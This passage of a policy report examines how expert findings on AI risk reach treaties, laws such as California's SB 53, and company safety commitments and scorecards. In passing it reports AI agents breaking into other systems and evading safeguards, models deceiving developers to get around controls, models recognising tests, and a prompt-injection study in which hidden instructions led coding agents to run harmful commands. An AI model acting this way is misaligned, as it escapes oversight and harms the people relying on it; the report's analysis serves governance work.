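*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists three conditions behind the Montreal Protocol's success: clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and financial arrangements that dealt with unequal costs. AI does not fully meet any of them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals for governing AI, counts the lack of international consensus on AI risks as one obstacle to an agreement. This obstacle is smaller than it may appear, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before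 scientists had explained the ozone hole. On financing, even the UN's proposed global fund for AI was not meant to cover the costs of complying with a treaty.

The lack of a substitute is a bigger problem. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* compares CFCs with fossil fuels and points out that CFCs were one product among many for the companies that made them. Google could survive limits on advanced AI models, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell little else. A treaty on specific practices, such as developers checking their own risk thresholds, would have more in common with the ozone case than a treaty against advanced AI in general, because a developer that switches to an outside auditor can keep selling the same model.

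Inspectors could also count CFCs in tonnes, and scientists could check governments' figures by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although official production was close to zero. A later study traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. AI risk has no agreed unit, and scientists can't detect it by sampling the air. Governments could count the computing operations used to train a model, but two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in capability and safety.

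Counting computing power would also raise the question of who controls the votes. The 1987 version of the protocol required a two-thirds majority of parties that together accounted for at least half of all consumption. If an AI treaty used the same rule, with computing power in place of CFC consumption, the United States could block any change alone, because it has three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. Under the ozone parties' present rule, it would have one vote among the developed countries and could not block a change alone. The United States would have more reason to join under the 1987 rule, while most other governments would have more reason to join under the present one.

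The biggest difference is political. The United States, home of the largest CFC producer, pressed for strong controls in 1987, but the current White House rejects global governance of AI.

### What governments took from the climate reports

The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set up the IPCC in 1988. When the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December, it asked for assessments of climate change and "realistic response strategies" (Keating 2026, *Q&A*). The resolution also asked for recommendations, including possible elements of a future climate convention. So the first IPCC report, in 1990, answered a request from governments that were already considering a treaty. The Assembly opened negotiations within four months of the report, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992.

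The IPCC's rules now require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", much like the restriction on the UN panel. Its findings have still entered several climate agreements:

| IPCC report | Finding | What governments later agreed |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment, 1990 | Emissions of carbon dioxide would have to fall by more than 60% at once to stabilise its concentration | The 1992 convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level, but sets no binding cuts |
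| Fifth assessment, 2013–14 | Risks grow with each further rise in temperature | The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to keep warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C |
| Special report on 1.5 °C, 2018 | Carbon dioxide emissions must fall about 45% from the 2010 level by 2030 to stay near 1.5 °C | The 2021 Glasgow decision repeats the 45% figure |
| Sixth assessment, 2021–23 | Greenhouse gas emissions must fall 43% from the 2019 level by 2030 to keep to 1.5 °C | The 2023 stocktake repeats the 43% figure and calls for a transition away from fossil fuels |

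The later figures show how a neutral panel can come close to giving instructions. Governments had chosen the 1.5 °C goal themselves, so the IPCC could calculate what it would take to meet it without recommending that anyone do so. Governments have not agreed on a comparable goal for AI. If they agreed, for example, that an outsider should test every frontier model before release, the UN panel could report each year how many models had been tested this way.

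Governments may decline to endorse a report even when they requested it. When they adopted the Paris Agreement, governments invited the IPCC to write its report on 1.5 °C of warming. But at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would only "note" it. UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so four countries could block the wording. The final text welcomed the report's "timely completion" but not its contents.

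The report would have looked like a failure in December 2018, but three years later, in Glasgow, governments wrote its central figure into their joint decision. By then the United States had a new president who supported climate action, which probably helped, but negotiators had the figure ready because of the report.

### What changed emissions

A treaty can quote a finding without reducing the harm the finding describes. Governments accepted the IPCC's first five assessments, yet the panel estimates that annual greenhouse gas emissions were 54% higher in 2019 than in 1990. The 1992 climate convention left each country free to decide how much to cut, and the Paris Agreement obliges countries to submit targets but not to meet them.

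In its 2023 report on the gap between promises and emissions, UNEP estimated that the policies in place when governments adopted the Paris Agreement would have raised emissions by 16% by 2030, while the policies of 2023 would raise them by 3%. Cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries account for part of that change, and nobody can say exactly how much of the rest to credit to the IPCC.

The limits on CFCs are a better example of treaty text that changed what factories did. They applied to named chemicals, had dates and bound every party. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the weakest since 1992. At its peak, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. One year is weak evidence because weather affects the hole's size, but the result is consistent with a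 slow recovery.

The ozone treaty excludes from a country's production figures any chemicals that factories use entirely as raw material for other products, but some of these chemicals leak. According to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these leaks, together with space debris, could delay the recovery of the ozone layer by up to a decade. An AI treaty that covered only models on sale could leave a similar gap, because companies also run powerful models internally, as OpenAI did in the incident that the UN panel examined.

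### The dispute over the next climate reports

Under the Paris Agreement, governments take stock of their progress every five years. The second stocktake is due to end at the COP33 climate conference in late 2028, and the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, would normally supply much of the evidence. But governments must first agree when the panel will publish the three main reports of its current cycle, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions.

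In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, governments in the IPCC failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timeline for its reports. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, fill gaps in the research and give more countries time to review the drafts.

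Those are reasonable concerns, since experts in poorer countries often have less support for reviewing thousands of pages. A later date would also suit governments that would rather not face new findings on fossil fuels during the stocktake. The public arguments alone do not show which motive matters more to any particular government.

*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables left at the end of the October meeting. Two would deliver all three reports by September or October 2028, and two would leave at least one until 2029. But the technical phase of the stocktake, when experts and negotiators examine the evidence, ends in June 2028. Even the fastest timetable would produce only the physical science report by then. The other two reports could still reach ministers before COP33, though with much less time for discussion.

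On 4 December 2026 the IPCC announced that governments had agreed on its 2027 budget, which lets its work continue. They postponed the decision on the timetable for its reports to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's work on physical science, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. Before the postponement, Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported a warning from the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, that the reports would be ready in time for the conference only if governments agreed on a timetable by the end of 2026. If he was right, at least one report will probably be late.

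A few governments can therefore weaken a report's influence before it is finished. This would be harder to do to the UN panel, because it does not need governments to agree on its timetable.

### Where AI findings could enter a treaty now

Four international processes could take up findings about AI as of early December 2026, although one of them has yet to begin:

| Process | Who could raise a panel's finding | Major AI powers outside |
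|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (not yet in force) | The delegation of any party, once the parties start to meet | China has not signed; the United States has signed but not ratified |
| UN human rights committees | Committee members, or anyone who sends them evidence | China for civil and political rights; the United States for children's rights |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Any delegation | None, but decisions need consensus |
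| A new global AI treaty (no formal negotiations) | Any UN member state, through the General Assembly | Probably the United States |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026. By then only the European Union had ratified the convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May.

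The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen of the other signatories are members, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. There is also a waiting period of at least three months, so even if four more signatories, three of them members, ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention could not take effect until 1 April 2027.

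Its parties would then meet as a conference, which may:

- exchange information on important legal, policy and technological developments;
- make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention;
- consider additions and amendments;
- hold public hearings with outside groups.

A delegation could use the exchange of information to present the UN panel's finding on risk thresholds, and could propose a hearing with the panel's co-chairs. The conference might then recommend that parties require outside checks, but it could not impose them. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so the convention has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's binding adjustments. The convention also does not set up its own scientific panel.

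However, each party must report to the conference within two years of joining. It must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it regards as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A panel's finding could be useful evidence, but the government makes the decision.

The convention applies fully to public authorities but lets each party choose how to deal with the private sector. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main principles and obligations to private companies. The EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act, so ratification adds little to what companies in Europe already have to do. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, though it does cover testing that could interfere with human rights. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether it would cover an incident like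 the one at OpenAI.

Besides reviewing countries, the UN's human rights committees publish general comments, which explain how a treaty already in force applies to a new problem. The committee on children's rights published one on digital technology, including AI, in 2021. Committees usually invite written evidence on a draft, so the UN panel could submit its findings on how AI affects children. General comments do not bind governments, but courts and national regulators sometimes rely on them.

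The choice of committee matters if the aim is to reach both China and the United States, the leading AI powers. China signed the treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, and the United States has not ratified the treaty on children's rights. Both are parties to the treaty against racial discrimination, whose committee has warned about the use of algorithms in policing. That committee could therefore consider evidence of biased AI systems when it reviews either country. A finding about AI agents that evade their safeguards would be much harder to fit into a treaty on discrimination.

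Under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, governments have discussed possible rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The UN panel is not allowed to study military AI, but a delegation could still cite its evidence on how civilian AI agents behave. Any one country can block an agreement in these talks.

### Proposals for a new AI treaty

Governments have shown no public sign of starting formal negotiations on a global treaty for civilian AI, though campaigners and researchers have proposed several. In September 2025, before the General Assembly appointed her to the panel, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. Its signatories, who include Bengio, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that nobody should allow. Ressa and Bengio, the panel's co-chairs, had therefore already made a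 request as individuals that they are not allowed to make as a panel. With less than four weeks left before the deadline, governments have announced no such agreement.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* makes a much more ambitious proposal, in which a single international institution would develop the most advanced AI while its member states banned such work everywhere else. The paper suggests that national bans could be a foundation for the treaty and that a scientific observatory could work alongside the institution. The UN panel could do some of an observatory's work, but its reports would not persuade countries to hand over their most valuable research. More recent work, such as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), has turned to what such treaties should aim for and how countries could leave them. That paper cites the Montreal Protocol alongside nuclear arms-control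 treaties.

A government that wanted a treaty could ask the General Assembly to set up a negotiating committee, as the Assembly did for climate change in December 1990. This needs a majority, not consensus, and the 117 governments that voted to appoint the panel's members would be more than enough. Like the 1988 resolution on climate change, the resolution could also ask the panel for a brief on the questions negotiators would face, such as which dangerous capabilities an outsider can reliably test for. Ideally, the treaty would put its technical limits in an annex that the parties could adjust after each annual report. A limit based on the computing power used in training, for example, would soon need revising as developers found ways to train equally capable models with less of it.

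Winning a vote to adopt an AI treaty would be easier than persuading the countries that matter most to join it. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness. But because American and Chinese companies want to sell their models in other countries, the treaty's parties could still set conditions for those sales in their own laws.

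## How expert findings become national and regional law

A legislature can set conditions for AI companies without waiting for a treaty. A bill based on a finding that embarrasses a few companies needs a majority and, usually, the signature of a president or governor, whereas at the UN almost all of 193 governments would have to accept the wording. A legislature can regulate only companies that do business in its territory, but the leading AI developers sell their models in most of the world, and several have their headquarters in California.

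Turning a finding into a statute takes five steps:

1. A legislator sponsors a bill and negotiates over its wording.
2. The drafters restate the finding as a duty. "Nobody outside the developers verifies their risk thresholds" describes a gap, while "a developer shall have an outside auditor verify its risk thresholds" tells someone to close it.
3. They set a threshold that determines which companies have the duty.
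4. They create a reporting channel by choosing who receives the information and how soon.
5. They attach a penalty and decide who can impose it.

An assessment panel can supply evidence for the second and third steps. The other three depend on political choices, such as how large a fine should be. California went through all five steps between 2024 and 2025, with an expert report partway through.

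### From a veto to a law in California

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to adopt comprehensive safety protocols before training such a model. A new state board would have issued guidance, updated the definition of the models covered and set standards for audits, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed SB 1047.

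Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He wanted rules based on evidence, and asked three experts to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

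Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported it, reviewed the group's draft, so neither side could easily dismiss the report as the other's work. The group published the draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Academics, businesses and civil-society groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), released in its final version on 17 June 2025, sets out eight principles and states that it does not argue for or against any particular bill. Its general approach is "trust but verify", meaning developers should disclose what they know about their models and outsiders should be able to check it. It supports this with the history of the tobacco and oil industries. ExxonMobil's researchers, for example, modelled global warming fairly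 accurately while the company publicly stressed uncertainty about it.

Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. In July he expanded it to include many of the report's ideas about transparency. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, 104 days after the report and a year after his veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI (the most advanced models). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

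### What the law took from the report and what it left out

The link between the report and the law is unusually easy to prove. The legislature named the working group and its report in the opening findings of SB 53, and the committee wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The table compares the report's main proposals with the law's text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

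| Proposal in the report | Clause in SB 53 | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety practices and tests | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments for each new model | Training data, which another California law partly covers, and figures on how people use the models |
| Outsiders should assess risks, with legal protection for independent researchers | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors | Any duty to use one, and protection for the researchers |
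| The law should protect whistleblowers, possibly including contractors | Developers may not punish staff who manage serious risks for reporting dangers to the authorities | Contractors; other staff have only the state's general protections |
| Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to | Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; the public can also report | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |
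| Thresholds should suit the law's purpose and change with the technology | The law covers models above 10^26 operations, adds duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and requires a yearly review | Thresholds based on a model's tested capabilities or number of users |

SB 53's most important omission is independent checking. An earlier version required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns. The report's sixth principle lists whistleblower protections, "third-party evaluations" and public information as key ways to increase transparency. The legislature repeated that sentence almost word for word in its findings, but left out the evaluations.

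The incident rules would also miss some serious events. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents broke into other systems in 2026, California's law would probably have required a report only if their conduct fitted that category. Bommasani and colleagues advised starting with a narrow definition and having officials widen it as they learned from the reports.

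California's thresholds follow the report less closely than the yearly review suggests. Bommasani and colleagues warned against relying on training computation alone, partly because it does not reflect how people use a model. They also warned against general measures of company size, since a small company can build an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did. California combined training computation with revenue, so a developer with a very capable model but modest revenue avoids the heavier duties.

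Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in 2026, so the company takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. Bad publicity may worry a large developer more than the fine. But the law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the state's attorney general can now sue them for breaking promises that were once voluntary.

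It is harder to say how much the report changed. Most of SB 53 did not originate with it, because SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster before the working group existed. The report's main effects were probably to steer Wiener towards disclosure and to make it easier for Newsom to sign a second bill on the same subject. Cuts to the bill after the report came out may have mattered as much. Anthropic supported the narrower bill, though some industry groups still opposed it.

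### What carries over to an international panel

Newsom had commissioned the report, and any bill based on it needed his signature, so it would have been awkward for him to reject his own experts' principles. No governor or prime minister has a similar stake in the UN panel's findings.

A government can create that stake by asking its own experts to apply an international report to national law. California did roughly this. Bommasani and colleagues based their account of AI's capabilities and risks on the International AI Safety Report, used the evidence to write principles for the state, and left Wiener to write the legal duties. The UN panel could support a similar group elsewhere by explaining its evidence and correcting misreadings, and leave any recommendations to the national experts.

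The UN panel could also copy part of the report's method without exceeding its mandate. Bommasani and colleagues compared thresholds based on the company, the cost of training, the model's capabilities and its effect on the public. For each, they considered when a developer would know the rule applied, how easy the quantity was to measure, and whether an outsider could verify it. A UN brief that made the same comparison would save legislators months of work, though the panel could not tell them which threshold to choose.

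The timing would be harder to copy. Wiener had a bill before the legislature when the report appeared, so he could use the report within weeks. A panel that wants its evidence in a statute should find out which bills are under consideration and when committees will amend them, because evidence published after the final vote can't be used until the next bill.

### Where lawmakers have used AI panel reports

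California's legislature also used the International AI Safety Report directly. The committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 adopted the report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and quoted its warning about acting too early on limited evidence or too late. Legislators could therefore read the report's main argument while considering the bill, less than eight months after the report was published.

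Some of the International AI Safety Report's language probably reached SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues, summarising the report, listed "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" among the risks with growing evidence. The findings of SB 53 list the same three dangers, in the same order, as possible results of malicious uses and malfunctions. The statute credits the California report but not the international one, so searching it for the international report's title would miss this probable influence.

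California's expert report influenced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act less directly. New York's legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025, five days before the final report, in which Bommasani and colleagues mentioned it as an existing proposal. The report therefore cannot have inspired the bill's original text, though the March draft might have influenced late changes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and she described it as building on California's framework. New York thereby adopted a structure that the report had helped to shape. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

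In the European Union, much of the evidence reached official guidance through people who had worked on the international report. The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. One of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, had been lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report. Rishi Bommasani, the California report's first author, had also helped write that international report. This kind of influence is hard to measure, because the same experts might have given the same advice if the international report had never existed.

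The clearest example from Asia is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a research agenda that scientists published in May 2025 after meeting at a conference hosted by Singapore. The Consensus states that it builds on the International AI Safety Report. It may influence what governments fund, but it does not bind developers.

California's experience suggests where to look for a panel's influence in other countries. Anyone tracing that influence on Brazil's AI legislation or Kenya's national AI strategy, for instance, should read committee reports, consultation papers and drafters' notes as well as the final texts. They should also check for national reports that repeat the panel's evidence without citing the original source.

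The UN panel's Preliminary Report, published in July 2026, has had less time to influence legislation. If legislators took it up as quickly as California's took up the International AI Safety Report, a committee would be using it by about the end of February 2027. Legislators would use it in a bill sooner if a sponsor were already looking for evidence on the subject.

### Delays and attempts to override state laws

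Governments can also weaken or postpone a law after passing it. Many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, which moves that date to December 2027. The act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission justified the delay by arguing that companies needed technical standards that were not yet ready. This is a reasonable objection to enforcing a vague duty, but the delay leaves job applicants without the law's full protection for longer. The UN panel concluded that methods for evaluating AI are critically underdeveloped. Supporters of the delay could cite this as a reason to wait for better tests, and opponents could cite it as a reason to require more testing now. The Commission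 proposed the delay in November 2025, before the panel had any members, so the panel did not cause it.

In the United States, the main threat to state AI laws comes from the federal government. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to identify state laws they considered too burdensome and to propose a single national framework.

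An executive order cannot repeal SB 53, but a federal statute could override it, and a court could strike it down. The act does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, and if a court rejects one part, the rest can survive. The state can also let developers report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal rule. A federal law could therefore keep the duty to report but transfer it to the federal system, or it could override California's rule without replacing it.

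Newsom justified signing SB 53 by presenting it as a model for other states, especially "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework," according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But if many states write different rules, the industry will have a stronger case for a single federal law. New York's decision to follow California reduces that problem.

The federal government has nonetheless acted on advanced AI when it saw a threat to security. The June 2026 executive order on early access to models created a classified process for deciding which models it covers. Tanner and colleagues report that the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge. It gave only a consultative role to the government's standards institute, whose AI centre has agreements to evaluate models from several leading developers.

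On 12 June the Commerce Department went further by using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare calls the overall result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Tanner and colleagues do not connect the order with any expert panel, though officials may have used a report without citing it. The choice of agencies suggests that this administration is most likely to use findings that fall within those agencies' work, such as one about AI agents breaking into computer networks, and less likely to use one about discrimination in hiring. Evidence used in a classified process is also hard to trace, so a panel could influence such a decision and never find out.

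### Drafting a law from one UN finding

The UN panel wrote in July that an evaluation "must" cover the whole system as people use it, including its tools, surroundings and users as well as the model. The panel used "must" to describe how to get a valid test result, and did not name anyone who has to run the test.

The panel's own evidence shows why the distinction matters. In one study, attackers hid instructions in documents or code that popular AI coding agents read, and up to 84% of attempts to make the agents run harmful commands succeeded. A developer that tested only how the model answered questions could miss this weakness. The risk also depends on who uses the system. A translation system that works well in English can endanger patients who speak Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In Tigrinya, one system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

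A state legislature could put the finding into law with five clauses:

1. Before a business releases an AI system or begins to use it extensively itself, it shall test the system as people will use it. The test shall cover the model, its tools and permissions, the environment in which it works and the foreseeable behaviour of its users.
2. This duty applies to a business with annual revenue above $500 million if the system can act on other computers without a person approving each action. A smaller business has 90 days to complete the test once such a system reaches one million monthly users in the state.
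3. The business shall publish a summary by the day of release and send the full results to the regulator. It shall list the tools and permissions it tested, name any outside testers, and describe every difference between the tested system and the released one.
4. Before giving the system new tools or wider permissions, the business shall repeat the tests that the change affects and update its report.
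5. A business that breaks these rules shall pay up to 1% of its annual revenue. Only the attorney general may sue for the penalty.

The second clause uses thresholds for both revenue and number of users because each has a different weakness. A company knows its revenue before release, and an outsider can often check it, but a revenue threshold misses small developers with influential products. A user threshold covers those developers, but nobody knows the number of users until after release. The condition about acting on other computers excludes simple chatbots, so a legislature worried about medical translation would need to add high-risk uses such as healthcare.

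The drafters also have to decide who runs the test when two companies are involved. Suppose a bank connects a developer's model to its payment system. The bank controls the permissions, while the developer knows more about the model. The bank should probably test the combined system, and the developer should have to give it the relevant results. SB 53 regulates only developers, so a law copied from it would not cover the bank.

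Testing every arrangement would be impractical. A system with ten optional tools has 1,024 combinations, even before counting different permission settings. A regulator could instead require tests of the standard version and of the version with every tool switched on. These tests could still fail to predict later behaviour, because the panel also found that some models may recognise when they are being tested. The state would therefore need incident reports after release, and staff with the expertise to investigate them.

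The finding supports the first clause and, less directly, the fourth. It does not show that $500 million is the right threshold or that 1% is a fair penalty. The panel could tell a legislative committee whether the draft describes a deployed system correctly, but legislators would have to justify the threshold and the penalty.

An early opportunity to use this evidence is in California, where the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and the developers it covers. The department must consider recent evidence and academics' input, so a panel member could submit the finding under their own name. The finding could support a definition that takes account of a model's tools, but only the legislature can add a duty to test the whole system.

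## How to get companies to act on a report

Companies have to obey a law even if they disagree with the experts who inspired it. Without a law, the UN panel has to rely on persuasion, because the General Assembly gave it no authority over companies. Unlike the European Commission, it cannot demand data from a developer. The panel therefore has to reach developers through people they depend on. Customers can make acting on a finding a condition of their contracts, investors and insurers can ask about it before they commit money, and publicity can make ignoring it embarrassing.

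Companies find it harder to refuse something they have already promised, so a critic should look first at what a developer has agreed to do.

### The promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed voluntary promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. More had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the total as 20.

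Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks from its most advanced models, which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. The deadline for publishing the thresholds was an AI summit in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

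In December 2025, ten months after the French summit, METR still counted only twelve published frameworks, so at most 12 of the 20 companies (60%) can have met the deadline. Leaving out xAI, which had published only a draft by then, lowers the figure to 55%. Outside those twelve, IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Counting both, as well as xAI, would raise the figure to 70%.

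The other six, including all three Chinese signatories, published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports eight failures, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung also count as failures. The commitments include no penalty for missing the deadline.

A company can also publish a framework that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve documents from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider", which most companies used for important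 decisions such as pausing development.

These scores measure documents rather than conduct, so a careless company that promises a lot could outscore a careful one that writes little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest, since it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

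Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) therefore argues for having independent reviewers check. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

Companies can also change what they promised. METR's *Published company policies* lists four new versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026, as many as the company had issued in over two years before that. A new version can be stricter, but in July 2026 reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Keeping a dated copy of a company's framework makes it easier to hold the company to it.

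Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said governments would need to back them with formal regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. California has since partly done this by letting its attorney general sue large developers that break their published frameworks.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The OECD runs the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Organisations answer the same set of questions about how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

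Companies are easier to compare when they all answer the same questions than when readers must work through twelve frameworks with different structures. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and a company can stop reporting. The G7's May 2026 update could not change this, because neither the G7 nor the OECD can compel a company to answer.

The questionnaire could still be an easy way to follow up on one of the UN panel's findings. The OECD could ask every developer whether anyone outside the company has verified its risk thresholds, who did it, and where to find the result. If a company left the answer blank, the gap would appear on the same page as its competitors' answers.

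### What the scorecards measure

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven independent experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) lists 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to information sharing. The grades follow the American university scale, from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

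Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which concerns risks to humanity as a whole. No company received more than a D+ in that area, and six of the nine failed.

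A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave the same three leaders 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. All three scores have since risen slightly, but the institute changed the indicators between editions, so a gain of 0.02 probably means nothing.

An overall grade can hide a serious objection. Krishan reports that the reviewers ranked Anthropic first while criticising its "questionable military engagements". eWeek points out that the grades also do not certify any particular model as safe, because they combine technical tests with governance and transparency. A company can therefore raise its grade by publishing more about the same model.

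Rankings also depend on what the graders count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, because they looked only at written commitments. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Scores depend on the standard of comparison too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, while SaferAI gave an earlier version about a third of the available marks because it compared AI companies with industries that have decades of practice.

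Research cited by Stelling and colleagues suggests that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. The UN panel could cite individual indicators from company scorecards as existing research, without grading anyone itself. A finding such as "nine of twelve companies do not do this" would be more useful to the panel than a grade of C+, because a company can dispute the fact or fix the problem.

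### Buyers, lenders, insurers and shareholders

A bad grade does not directly cost a company money, but the people who supply its money can attach conditions. The table shows four ways they could do this in response to the UN panel's finding that no outsider verifies the leading developers' risk thresholds.

| Who asks | What they could ask for | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A large customer | An outside assessor's report before signing a contract | The customer can buy from a competitor |
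| A lender | A new report every year as a condition of the loan | The lender can withhold the loan, or demand early repayment if the developer later breaks the condition |
| An insurer | The report before it quotes a price | The insurer can charge more or exclude AI risks |
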